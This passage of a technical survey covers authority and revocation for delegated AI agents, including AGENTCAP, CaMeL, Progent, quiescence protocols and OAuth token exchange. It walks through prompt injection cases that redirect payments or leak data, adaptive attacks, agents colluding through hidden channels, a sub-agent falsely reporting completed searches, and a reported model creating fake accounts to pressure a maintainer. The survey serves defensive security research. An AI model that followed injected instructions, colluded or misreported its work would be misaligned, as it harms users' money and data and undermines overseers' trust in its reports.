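The agent made far fewer calls when the gateway refused them, so part of the difference in calls comes from how soon it gave up. The agent used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, and only 4 of the study's 60 runs passed the benchmark's test of success. The counts are therefore weak evidence of how much a capable agent would do after a failed revocation, but they do show that an agent can keep changing files and databases after the receiver has stored the notice.

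Receipts from gateways are stronger evidence, but an action that a gateway allowed just before blocking the delegation may still take effect later. Liu and colleagues compared three definitions of completion on eight test cases, only one of which was actually complete. Treating storage of the notice as completion gave seven false positives, treating receipts as completion gave five, and their full definition gave none. They built the cases to cover known failures, so these numbers aren't error rates for real systems.

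A company could use the stages to decide when to resume work. An orchestrator might pause risky calls until every gateway has produced a receipt, and stop the affected tasks if any receipt is missing. Liu and colleagues' monitoring program also records violations, so a late receipt can't turn a failed revocation into a successful one. But its verdict applies only to the listed gateways and calls during the stated period. If the company forgot to list a gateway, the program could report success while that gateway still accepted the token.

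### Work that outlives its token

A service may check a token when it accepts a request but not when it carries out the work. For example, a flight-booking agent might ask an airline at 18:00 to hold two seats and buy them at midnight. The airline's system checks the token and puts the purchase in a queue. If the user revokes the token at 20:00, the purchase still goes through, because the system doesn't check the token again before buying the seats.

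Zhu and Wang identify several other ways for authority to survive revocation. An agent may have used its token to get a separate credential, which stays valid until someone revokes it too. It may have made a reservation that another program can later turn into a purchase. It may also have set a timer, or a webhook that automatically messages another service to start work. Any of these could continue elsewhere after an operator has revoked the token, received confirmation that the task is cancelled and seen the agent's process exit.

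Cancelling a task in the common agent protocols doesn't ensure that it stops. *Airlock* (2026) compares their rules. In A2A, the other agent attempts to cancel the task, "but success is not guaranteed". A2A also has no single command to cancel everything, so an operator has to list the tasks and cancel them one by one. In MCP, the receiver of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". A protocol can't guarantee much more, because some work may already be impossible to recall.

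The same thing can happen inside a single program. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that in some agent frameworks, a tool's action could take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled.

### Checking that no authority remains

Zhu and Wang propose a four-step protocol for establishing that nothing more can happen under a withdrawn authority. They call this condition root-scoped quiescence, because it concerns authority from one root and allows other work to continue.

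1. **Cut:** the root issuer retires its current authority, which has a version number, and moves to the next version. From then on, nobody can create or extend permissions under the old version. The issuer also fixes the list of services to check and the list of messages that passed work between them.
2. **Fences:** each service installs a barrier at the point where an action becomes final. After that, it rejects any action that depends on the old version, including work that it had already queued.
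3. **Accounting:** each service reports what happened to every task, credential, job and reservation that depended on the old version. Each message between services must have exactly one recorded outcome: accepted, rejected or expired.
4. **Verdict:** a verifier combines the reports and decides whether any authority remains.

Services can't all install their fences at the moment of the cut, so some actions may become final after the cut but before a service's fence is in place. The protocol doesn't reverse these actions, but it requires a signed receipt for each. Messages must be accounted for separately, because two services can both correctly report that they have no work left while a job is in transit between them.

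The verifier returns one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means the evidence is complete and nothing on the list can still act under the old version. "Not quiescent" means the verifier has found a specific problem, such as an open job. "Indeterminate" means evidence is missing or contradictory. The verifier never changes a verdict to "quiescent" just because time has passed.

The protocol handles shared agents more carefully than VERA does. If C started a job under A's authority and that authority is withdrawn, C may not continue just because it also has a grant from B. It must first transfer the job to B's authority, which requires a new authorisation check and leaves the job's contents unchanged. This prevents C from using B's grant to justify work that B never authorised. The protocol also records whether a job needs authority from either A or B, or from both. If it needs both, C can't transfer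 it to B alone.

Zhu and Wang tested 17 cases, all with the expected results.

| Case | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | A late action took effect |
| Cut without a fence | 1 | A late action took effect; not quiescent |
| Cut and fence | 2 | The service rejected the late action; quiescent |
| Cut and fence with a restart or an outdated process | 2 | The service rejected the late action; quiescent |
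| Transfer to another root's authority | 1 | The work continued; quiescent |
| Two actions accepted before the fence | 1 | Both had receipts; quiescent |
| An open job or a message in transit | 2 | Not quiescent |
| An opaque service or a missing fence | 2 | Indeterminate |
| Repeated requests, partial authority and false or reopened records | 4 | The protocol rejected the invalid ones |

The late-action tests isolate the effect of the fence. In each, a worker process scheduled an action, acknowledged a cancellation and then tried to complete the action. The worker succeeded after cancellation alone and after a cut without a fence, but failed whenever the fence was in place. A separately written program confirmed all 17 results and rejected 44 deliberately altered records. Because the tests used a simulated service, they show that the software follows the protocol's rules, but not that an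 airline or a cloud provider could supply the evidence.

Getting that evidence is the main practical obstacle. Some services provide no complete list of pending work, no fence and no reliable record of final outcomes. A queue containing a purchase scheduled for midnight can look exactly like an empty one from outside such a service. Zhu and Wang prove that no verifier can always distinguish the two, by much the same reasoning as in the proof about stage C3. The correct verdict is "indeterminate", and it may remain so permanently. An MCP or A2A cancellation wouldn't change it, because an acknowledged cancellation doesn't establish that the work has stopped.

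An operator can respond by isolating the service or checking the account by hand. For purchases and other actions that are hard to undo, it would be better to prevent the problem. The service could check for revocation again just before completing the purchase, or let the reservation lapse unless the agent confirms it with a valid token.

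## What tokens stop when an agent is misled or misbehaves

Revocation helps only after somebody notices that an agent has gone wrong. Until then, the agent's token and the checks around it have to limit the damage. *AGENTCAP*, by Suresh and Gao of Virginia Tech, describes a system that combines signed tokens with rules about what an agent may ask for, and tests it on two public prompt injection benchmarks.

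### One payment through AGENTCAP

Suppose a user asks an assistant to check their balance and then send $900 in rent to account 4471. The payment takes five steps:

1. **Proposal:** the model proposes a call to the payment tool, with 4471 as the recipient, and declares its purpose as `send_payment`.
2. **Policy checks:** a wrapper around the tools passes the proposal to the policy engine. This is ordinary software, and it applies seven checks.
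3. **Token:** if the proposal passes, the engine signs a token with Ed25519. Under the researchers' banking policy, the token lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment.
4. **Gateway check:** the gateway, which is the enforcement point, checks that the token is still valid and that the agent, action and resource match those in it.
5. **Execution:** the gateway forwards the call to the tool.

Suppose the assistant also reads the user's recent transactions. One has a description, written by whoever made that payment, containing an instruction to send the rent to account 9902 instead. The model follows the instruction and proposes the new payment.

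| Policy check | Would the payment to 9902 pass? |
|---|---|
| The agent still has permission to act at all | Yes |
| The tool is in the policy's catalogue | Yes |
| Protected arguments come from an acceptable source | No |
| The policy allows the declared purpose | Yes |
| The agent's trust score is high enough | Yes |
| The agent holds any prerequisite tokens, here one for reading the balance | Yes |
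| The new token would not complete a forbidden combination | Yes |

Without the third check, the engine would sign a genuine token and the gateway would accept it. The token permits one payment from the user's account to any recipient. The declared purpose wouldn't prevent a wrong payment either, because the model supplies it.

The token has no field for the recipient, so the gateway can't check the recipient against the token. The payment goes to the account the engine approved only because the wrapper, which AGENTCAP trusts, passes the call on unchanged. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes IntentFlow, a system that adds a safeguard by hashing the approved call with its arguments and comparing the hash again just before the tool runs.

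The trust score is meant to stop an agent that keeps testing the rules. By default it starts at 0.8. Each refusal or abnormal result multiplies it by 0.7, and each normal result closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. The banking policy requires 0.8 for payments, so one refusal at the default starting score lowers it to 0.56, and the agent then needs 79 normal results before it can pay anyone. An attacker could therefore block the rent payment by injecting an instruction that is refused.

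### Where an argument came from

The third check concerns argument provenance, the source of each value in a call. The policy's author marks the user's request and certain application fields as trusted, marks free text from elsewhere as untrusted, and lists the arguments that need protection. AGENTCAP tracks the values each source supplied. Account 4471 passes because it appears in the user's request, while account 9902 fails because it appears only in a transaction description.

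Comparing values works well for account numbers, because an altered number doesn't match any trusted value. It works less well for detecting leaks. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a monitor that checks outgoing calls for protected data. It finds exact copies and the results of transformations registered in advance, but misses arbitrary paraphrases.

Another approach attaches a label to each value and updates it as software combines values. In *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026), a label contains the value's sources O, its trust level τ and any unmet conditions B. Two values combine as follows:

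merge((O₁, τ₁, B₁), (O₂, τ₂, B₂)) = (O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂), B₁ ∪ B₂)

A message made from a trusted template and text from a web page therefore gets the web page's trust level.

Sometimes the correct value comes from an untrusted source. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay the bill in a certain file, which contains the amount and the recipient. The agent can't pay the bill if the policy treats the file as untrusted, but if the file is treated as trusted, anyone who can change it can choose who gets the money.

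A trusted source can also supply the wrong value. In an example from Ameur and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send a summary to their manager, and the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. The user didn't choose that recipient, even though the directory is trustworthy and nobody injected anything. In a test with 50 such mistakes, a check on provenance alone let all 50 through. IntentFlow, which also compares each value with a list of what the user authorised, blocked all 50 and allowed all 50 legitimate requests.

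The researchers also ran 200 attacks with different sets of checks.

| Checks in use | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| Provenance of arguments | 101 |
| Match with the user's request | 74 |
| Both, plus rules for web addresses and database queries | 24 |

All 24 remaining attacks changed the content of an email, calendar event or file, not where it went. The test gave IntentFlow the correct list of what the user wanted and labelled the documents that contained attacks. A real system would have to infer both, so the test shows only how well the comparison works when those inputs are right.

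### Benchmark results

AGENTCAP tested GPT-4o, from 2024, and the newer GPT-5.4 on two benchmarks. AgentDojo puts an agent to work in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office environments, and AGENTCAP used its 97 tasks without attacks and 949 combinations of a task and an attack. InjecAgent supplied another 1,054 attacks, in which the agent gets a prepared tool result instead of a full environment.

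| Benchmark and model | Attack success, before and after | User's task completed under attack, before and after | Loss on tasks without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 69.92% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 69.92% | 2.0 points |

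The fall in attack success is far too large to be due to chance. The utility figures are less certain because the researchers ran each condition only once. On AgentDojo's 97 tasks, a 3.1-point loss is three tasks and a 7.2-point loss is seven.

Three kinds of attack still worked on GPT-4o. Some aimed only to change what the agent told the user, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others changed an argument that the policy didn't protect, or arrived through a field that the policy's author had forgotten to mark as untrusted. The researchers set the policies before the runs, so GPT-5.4 presumably faced the same gaps. Its 0% shows only that none of the benchmark's attacks got it to exploit a gap, not that the policies were complete.

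The researchers wrote the policies by hand from the tools' descriptions and the benchmark's user tasks. The rules don't match particular attack texts, but few companies would know their users' tasks this well in advance. The attacks were also fixed, and the researchers leave attackers who adapt to the system to future work.

Speed is not a problem. Issuing a token took a median of 67 microseconds, checking one took 80, and checking a three-level chain took 151.

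### How much of this is due to the tokens

The benchmarks compare all of AGENTCAP with no protection, so they don't show the effect of the signed tokens separately from that of the policy and provenance checks. The tokens probably contributed little, because the policy engine decides whether to allow a call before any token exists. The benchmarks' attacks also work by changing what the model asks for, not by forging, stealing or reusing tokens. If the engine had sent its decision straight to the tool, the results would probably have been the same.

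In a smaller test that supports the same conclusion, AGENTCAP completed a task and blocked all three malicious calls in it. A system with only the limits on lifetime and number of calls allowed eight calls before it reached the call limit.

Signatures matter more when agents delegate. In two other small tests, agents made nine attempts to widen a delegated token or use it in an unrelated session, and AGENTCAP blocked all nine. However, a child token must have the same action and resource as its parent, and only its lifetime, number of calls and remaining delegation depth can be reduced. The research agent in the briefing example therefore couldn't narrow a token for the whole document index to one for only the contracts.

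*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reaches similar results without signatures. The system's policy is a list of rules about tools and their arguments, and ordinary software checks each call against it. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can hold together, then checks whether the new policy permits any call that the old one didn't. Narrower policies take effect automatically, and wider ones need approval. This applies attenuation to successive policies for one agent instead of successive agents in a chain.

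For example, a user might ask an agent to do what an email from Alice asks, and Alice wants a summary of recent emails posted on Slack. Progent has to widen the policy so that the agent can read those emails and post to Slack. One of the emails then tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. Forwarding the inbox also requires a wider policy, and the approver has to notice the difference between the two requests.

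With GPT-4o, Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. To simulate a careless user, that test automatically approved every policy update that widened the agent's permissions. Progent guarantees that permissions won't widen only between approvals, so the result depended on the model not proposing harmful changes. When a person reviewed the changes, attack success fell to 0%. Only 6% of updates needed approval.

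The AGENTCAP paper also tests Progent on the same 949 attacks and reports a similar rate of attack success. Progent completed fewer tasks than AGENTCAP, both without attacks (68.04% against 78.35%) and under attack (59.64% against 74.88%). But a model wrote Progent's policies during the runs, while people had written AGENTCAP's beforehand. *Bounded Agents* compares its own system with Progent when Progent also has handwritten policies. Both systems stopped all the attacks, and their task completion differed by less than two percentage points in banking and office work. AGENTCAP's higher task completion may therefore come mostly from who wrote the policies.

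### Attackers who adapt

Ma and colleagues tested ten defences against attacks in which a language model rewrites the hidden instruction up to six times, given only the success rate of each version. PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected text, blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adapted attacks succeeded. Only 7.7% succeeded against Progent, compared with 52.4% with no defence, and the adapted attacks did no better against it than the fixed ones. The researchers explain that Progent often permits only tools that read data, so a call that changes something fails however the attacker words the instruction.

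AGENTCAP's rules also don't depend on wording, so they might hold up equally well. Its weak point would be the fields and arguments the policy's author missed, which an adaptive attacker could find by trial and error.

### Frameworks that check the tool but not the arguments

Common agent software gives developers much less protection by default. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of three systems: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for payment agents. The "capability gates" of the title are lists of the tools an agent may use, not capability tokens. All three systems let a developer set such a list, but none checks by default whether the user or operator has authorised the particular arguments in a tool call.

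In a demonstration with LangChain and a simulated payment service, a misled model issues a call to change a merchant's payout account to the attacker's. LangChain runs the call because the tool is on the list and the account number is valid text. This makes the agent a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. Mellafe Zuvic describes this behavior as an unsafe default rather than a software bug, because developers can add their own checks.

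The paper's remedy, ScopeGate, compares arguments with lists and limits that the operator sets and the model can't change. It refused 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorised calls that a GLM-5.2 model tried over 40 rounds, with feedback on why each attempt had failed. It also allowed all ten legitimate calls. Testing revealed that an earlier version wrongly accepted the special value NaN ("not a number") as an amount. Comparing NaN with a limit always gives "false", so a test for amounts above the limit never triggers.

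A fixed list has the same weakness as provenance checks. If a company has approved two suppliers, a hidden instruction can still lead the agent to pay the second supplier money owed to the first.

Mellafe Zuvic also reports how often 27 models attempted an unauthorised call when the hidden instruction presented it as part of the user's task. The average was 60.3% for cheap models and 18.9% for leading ones. A company that uses cheap models as sub-agents may therefore have its most easily misled agents at the end of the delegation chain, closest to the tools.

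### Checking whether a subtask fits the request

Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, adds a check on meaning. Before a central service signs a token for a delegated subtask, it compares the subtask with the user's original goal in three stages:

1. It searches the description for suspicious words, such as "exfiltrate".
2. A small language model judges whether the subtask contradicts the goal.
3. If the model finds a contradiction but the description contains ordinary words such as "verify" and no suspicious ones, the service overrides the model and accepts the subtask.

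An attacker who knew this could add "verify" to the description. With an unmodified language model, the intent check caught 13.3% of the 150 attacks in Patil's benchmark. Training on 190 examples of government work raised the model's own detection rate from 1.7% to 88.3%, but the intent check caught only 13% of carefully paraphrased attacks.

Some descriptions don't contain enough information for any check. In one of Patil's examples, an agent has to "assess applicant records for potential program ineligibility". This could be a routine review or a way to deny benefits to people from a certain group.

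SentinelAgent also checks each call against a list of permitted operations, and each result against a list of permitted types. These two checks stopped all 150 attacks without the intent check, and none of the three blocked any of the 366 legitimate requests. Patil wrote both the attacks and the defence, and gave every kind of attack at least one feature that these checks could catch. Patil concludes that the intent check is useful mainly for stopping some attacks earlier. An attack with harmless wording, a permitted operation and a permitted type of result would pass all three.

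### Permitted actions that do harm together

The system in *Bounded Agents* keeps a record of each session so that it can block forbidden combinations of actions. For example, it stops an agent that has read confidential data from sending anything outside the company.

To test this, Muruaga inserted the attacker's call just after the agent's first legitimate call. The result doesn't depend on whether the model would have resisted the attack, so it measures the enforcement more directly than AGENTCAP's benchmarks do. The InjecAgent results come from a similar test without a live model.

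| Attack | Success without the system | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% |
| AgentDojo: destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo: manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| InjecAgent: stealing data (544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |

Stealing data takes at least two actions, so banning the combination stops it. Most of the direct-harm attacks that got through needed only one permitted action, and the system doesn't check an action's arguments. The few AgentDojo attacks that succeeded mostly used the same kind of action as the user's task, such as creating a calendar event.

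Muruaga proves that no sequence of permitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome if the list of bans covers every such outcome and the software handles actions one at a time. The first condition is demanding. When Muruaga removed one pair of actions from the list, 39.9% of attempted data thefts succeeded. An agent can also get around a ban on a pair by adding a step, for instance by copying a document into a new file and sending the new file to a colleague. Stopping this requires a ban on the sequence of three actions.

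The bans also interfere with legitimate tasks, because many involve reading something and then sending it. On AgentDojo, agents' task completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points under strict enforcement, and by 8.6 points when a simulated user could approve sensitive actions.

### CaMeL's labels on data

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, uses "capability" in a different sense. Its capabilities are labels on pieces of data, which record where the data came from and who may read it. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works:

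1. A privileged model sees the user's request, but none of the data that the tools return. It writes a short program that specifies which tools to call.
2. An interpreter runs the program. If it needs to summarise or search some text, it sends the text to a second, quarantined model that has no access to sensitive tools.
3. The interpreter tracks the labels as the program combines values.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a policy. For example, it can refuse to email private data to somebody who may not read it.

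In the rent example, the program would contain account 4471 before any model read the transaction description, so the hidden instruction couldn't add or redirect a payment. CaMeL needs no signatures because one trusted interpreter keeps all the labels, much as early operating systems kept their programs' capabilities.

Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of their ten defences, but it also caused the largest loss of completed tasks on four of five models. Planning in advance is difficult when a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list, because the privileged model can't read the list. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL was much slower than filters and special prompts, partly because it has to generate whole programs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that CaMeL's programs use a form of Python, which makes it hard to prove in advance how information will flow through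 them.

The approach may not suit every kind of agent. *INFUSE* (2026) reports tests with agents that type commands into a computer's shell. Simplified versions of CaMeL and Progent, adapted to check those commands, did not measurably improve security. The result applies only to these adaptations, but useful rules are probably harder to write for shell commands, because a single command can do the work of many separate tools.

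CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when agents delegate. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent their own copies of CaMeL, without extra data policies. They asked the orchestrator to message Julie on Slack with a summary of job applicants, and hid an instruction in the database. The database agent and the orchestrator both treated the hidden text as data. But the orchestrator put the summary, including that text, into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as an instruction from its user. The notification agent's privileged model read the hidden text and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

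Using a separate CaMeL for each agent leaves a gap in the guarantee, which multi-CaMeL addresses by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In the researchers' multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL, so the benchmark's attacks rarely exploited the gap. Multi-CaMeL also reduced the number of completed tasks, though only modestly for the strongest models.

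A capability token that permitted only Slack messages to Julie would have blocked the email but not an instruction to change the summary, so tokens and labels complement each other. If the agents belonged to different companies, the labels might need signatures too, so the receiving agent could check who attached them.

### Harmful actions and false reports within scope

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a customer service agent that issues a refund within its limit. An ordinary permission check can't determine whether this refund needed a manager's approval or the customer's consent. More detailed rules could cover approval and consent, but they would still be of little help in assessing the quality of the agent's judgement. They are also unreliable for checking text. An email to the right person can contain a fraudulent link, as in the attacks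 that got past IntentFlow.

An agent can also stay within its scope and make a false report. Suppose the sub-agent in the briefing example runs one search, receives 20 results, and reports that none of the company's 400 contracts has an exclusivity clause. The orchestrator could discover the lie from the enforcement point's log, which would show only one search. But if the sub-agent had retrieved all 400 contracts and ignored their contents, the log would look the same as if it had reported honestly.

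SentinelAgent's check on results has the same limit, because it examines a result's type but not its content. The system in *Bounded Agents* logs each action before it runs, so the log shows what the gateway allowed but not whether the action worked. Someone has to check the work itself, perhaps by having a second agent repeat a sample of the searches.

### Agents that collude

Suppose the research agent may read contracts but not send email, while a reporting agent may email customers but has no access to the contracts. Each token looks safe on its own, but if the research agent passes a contract to the reporting agent in an ordinary message, together they can leak it. AGENTCAP points out that a message between agents conveys no authority, but the reporting agent needs no extra authority to email text it already has.

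A shared session record can catch this because it contains both the reading and the sending, but it fails if the agents work in separate sessions. Muruaga designed 24 attack variants with full knowledge of the system, and the only one that succeeded read the data in one session and sent it in another. Patil also leaves collusion through hidden channels unsolved. For instance, one agent could pass information to another through the names of the files it creates.

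### Dishonest verifiers and routes around them

All these protections depend on the enforcement point checking tokens and applying their limits. A dishonest tool owner can carry out a request without any token, or ignore the limits in one. AGENTCAP assumes that its policy engine, wrapper, gateway and keys are secure. Patil acknowledges that an attacker who took over SentinelAgent's central service would void every guarantee, and suggests requiring signatures from two of three separate services. This would make tokens harder to forge, but wouldn't help against a tool that doesn't enforce them.

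A dishonest operator might also change the log. In *Bounded Agents*, each entry contains a hash of the one before it, so altering or removing an entry in the middle breaks the chain. The operator could still delete the most recent entries, because the remaining ones form a valid chain. Regularly publishing the latest hash somewhere else would expose the deletion.

Even an enforcement point that works correctly has no effect on actions that don't pass through it. An agent with a shell, a logged-in browser or an ordinary password can use those instead, and any account it opens itself is outside every delegation chain. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that during a test, a model had created fake accounts to pressure a software project's maintainer.

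Zhou and Zhang describe several ways to close such routes. One system intercepts all of a browser's web requests, and another restricts what the programs behind MCP tools can do on their machine. A third keeps passwords and other credentials with a separate custodian, which carries out only the operation the user approved. For a company that runs its own agents, the simplest arrangement is probably to have the tools accept calls only from the gateway and to block the agents' machines from connecting to anything else.

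## Central authorisation servers or tokens narrowed by their holders

In OAuth token exchange, a central service issues every token in a delegation chain, so agents never sign tokens themselves. This is the main alternative to designs such as Biscuit, in which each holder makes the next, narrower token. A company whose tools accept calls only from its own gateway already depends on a central service, and could use one to issue tokens too.

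### The briefing with token exchange

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, or RFC 8693, has been an IETF standard since January 2020. A program sends an authorisation server one or two tokens and gets a different one back. The subject token identifies the person the work is for, and an optional actor token identifies the party that will do it. In the briefing example, the messages could go like this:

1. The user approves the briefing, and the login server issues the orchestrator a token.
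2. The orchestrator sends the server this token as the subject token, a token identifying the research agent as the actor token, and the narrower scope it wants.
3. The server checks both tokens against its policy and signs a new token for the research agent.
4. The research agent makes the same kind of request for the sub-agent.
5. The sub-agent sends the search tool its own token, and the tool checks the server's signature, the expiry and the scope.

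The agent that receives a task can also make the request itself. *AI Agent Identity*, a guide from the identity software company ZITADEL, recommends this approach, with the user's token as the subject and the agent's token as the actor.

The sub-agent's token would include these fields:

```
{
  "sub": "user-417",
  "act": {
    "sub": "contracts-subagent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "research-agent",
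      "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
    }
  }
}
```

The first `sub` is the user, and the outermost `act` is the agent now acting, with the earlier agents nested inside it. Under RFC 8693 this history is optional and for information only, so a service must base its decision on the user and the current agent. The server signs the whole record once, and the tool has no signatures from the orchestrator or the research agent to check.

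| | Token exchange | Tokens narrowed by holders (Niyikiza's draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to the login server | 3 | 1 |
| Tokens the sub-agent sends to the tool | 1 | 3 |
| Who signed them | The login server | The login server, the orchestrator and the research agent |
| Extra requests if the research agent starts 200 more sub-agents | 200 | None |

RFC 8693, the OAuth token exchange standard, doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the token exchanged for it. Whether it is narrower depends on the server's policy, and the tool can't detect a mistake because it receives only the last token. When holders narrow tokens themselves, the tool receives the whole chain and can compare each token with its parent.

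### Outages, policy, records and privacy

If the login server fails at 10:01, the research agent can keep searching with its existing token until 10:30, but it can't get a narrower one for the sub-agent. It may then give the sub-agent its own token, which is worse than letting the research agent make a narrow one. In *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*, Karp (2026) argues against preventing delegation. When the server is working, it adds a network round trip to each delegation, but this is usually short compared with a model call.

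In return, a server can apply rules that changed after the user approved the task. If the company decides at 10:01 that sub-agents may no longer search the contracts, the server can refuse the request at 10:02. A holder-made token would work until the tool received the new rule. A server can also compare sibling tokens, so it can refuse the third of the five 50-cent tokens in the earlier budget example.

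The server's log gives the company a single record of all delegations. If holders extend the chains themselves, the company might never learn that the sub-agent existed unless the search tool sends it a log. But if another company owns the tool, a signed chain is better evidence for that company, because it can check which keys approved each step without relying on the login server's records.

The designs also expose information to different parties. With token exchange, the login server can see which agents work on which tasks, while the tool needs to see very little. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends opaque tokens where disclosure matters. These are strings with no readable content, which the tool sends to the server to find out what they permit. The tool then gets only the facts it needs, but the server also sees when the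 agent uses the tool. Holder-made chains reveal nothing more to the server after the first token, but the tool receives the full contents of every token in the chain.

### Contracts held by another company

If an outside law firm stores the contracts, its search tool may accept tokens only from the firm's own authorisation server. Kasselman and colleagues recommend a two-stage exchange. The agent first exchanges its token at its own company's server for a signed grant addressed to the law firm's server. It then presents the grant to the law firm's server and receives a token for the search tool. The law firm must trust the company's server, but it still controls what its own server issues.

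A holder-made chain needs no server at the law firm. The search tool only has to accept the company's root key and interpret the scope correctly. Interpreting the scope is currently the harder part, because even the two most similar drafts, Niyikiza's and Asor's, define a maximum depth of 2 differently, and two companies would have to agree on far more than that. OAuth's cross-company method requires more messages, but much of the software for it already exists.

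### Revocation in each design

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper prepared for the OpenID Foundation, describes token exchange as centralising policy and simplifying revocation but adding latency. For tokens that agents narrow offline, it calls revocation "largely unsolved". If the user withdraws the first agent's access, it finds "no clear, immediate mechanism to propagate that revocation down a chain of offline tokens".

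This is right about the delay, since a tool can't receive revocation notices while it is offline. But the notices don't have to pass from agent to agent. The sub-agent sends the orchestrator's token along with its own, so once the search tool has been notified that `brief-0` is invalid, it can refuse every chain that starts with that token. This works even for sub-agents the login server has no record of, provided the tool checks every token in the chain against its list of revoked tokens.

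With token exchange, the server issues the sub-agent's token and can look it up, but the token needn't contain the identifiers of the tokens it was derived from. RFC 8693 leaves it to each implementation whether revoking one token also revokes those derived from it. To revoke the derived tokens, the server has to trace them in its own records and then notify any tool that checks tokens offline, so revocation is simple only if tools check each call with the server.

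South also distinguishes revoking an agent's tokens from removing the agent, because a compromised agent that remains registered may be able to get new tokens. South recommends deleting the agent's identity from the company's directory through SCIM, a standard that companies already use to create and delete employees' accounts across services. The directory then has to notify every connected service, so that no old permissions remain. An agent known only by its key has no directory entry to delete, so each tool would have to block the key.

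### When each design makes sense

Inside one company, a central server is usually the better choice because the company already runs a login system that its tools can reach, and its administrators want to change rules in one place. South concludes that existing OAuth methods work well for agents in a single organisation that act while the user is present. They may fall short for agents that work alone for hours, cross between organisations or serve several people at once. For example, South says no popular protocol supports an agent in a group chat whose members have different permissions.

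There is also evidence of real use. According to *On-behalf-of identity at machine speed*, a post by the security vendor Oleria, Uber published such an architecture in May 2026. An on-call agent calls an investigation agent, which calls a gateway to MCP tools, with a token exchange at every step. Uber adapted RFC 8693 to suit its internal audits. The published tests of AIP's offline chains, by contrast, ran on one machine.

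Tokens narrowed by their holders work better than a central server when agents start many short-lived helpers, lose their network connection, or use services that share no server. They also suit principals who don't want a login provider to have a record of every subtask. Their main drawback is that each tool must compare scopes correctly and have an up-to-date list of revocations.

A company can combine the two approaches. In the briefing example, the login server could issue the research agent a token that allows one further delegation, and the research agent could then make the sub-agent's token itself. The company would have a record of every long-running agent without handling a request for each five-minute sub-agent. For payments and deletions, the tools could still check with the server before acting.

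Another combination helps with older services that accept only an API key. South suggests that a gateway check the agent's detailed token and then replace it with the key. The service can't enforce the token's limits, so enforcement depends entirely on the gateway, which must also keep the key from the agent.

Kasselman and colleagues describe another use of token exchange, inside a tool made up of several smaller services. If these services pass the agent's access token to one another, it may end up in a log, and a thief could take it from there and use it for a different request. The tool can instead exchange the access token for a transaction token, which fixes details of the transaction, such as the amount, and can't start a new one.

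### The broker in "Delegation Without Trust"

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, tested a broker that combines server-issued tokens with append-only limits like those in macaroons. An agent asks the broker for each narrower token, and every tool call also passes through the broker. The broker signs tokens with HMAC and binds each one to the identity of the program that may use it. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a security product for agents, and they have not released the broker's code.

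They began with eight requirements for a safe system: a traceable chain of authority, narrowing at each step, tokens bound to their holders, short lifetimes, key rotation, revocation, a full audit record, and enforcement outside the model. They then examined four common ways of building agents. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read MCP's authorisation rules.

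| System | Requirements met by default |
|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | None |
| CrewAI 1.15.13 | None |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | None |
| MCP, July 2026 revision | Short lifetimes in full, several others in part, but no narrowing at each step |

This agrees with Mellafe Zuvic's finding that common frameworks don't check whether anyone authorised a call's arguments. The scores for MCP are less certain because the paper rates it twice, as a framework and as a standard, and the ratings differ on key rotation, revocation and audit.

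Dantuluri and Sundi compared the broker with a runtime they wrote to represent common practice. This runtime gave every agent the same broad bearer token and let the model decide what to do. The broker blocked four attacks that succeeded against the runtime: misuse of an agent's legitimate authority, reuse of a stolen token, escalation of permissions through prompt injection, and takeover of a sub-agent.

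The paper defines a confused deputy as an authorised agent that an attacker steers towards an unintended use. The broker can block such a use only if the agent's token does not permit it. If the research agent's token lets it search any collection, and hidden text makes it search the wrong one, the broker will allow the call.

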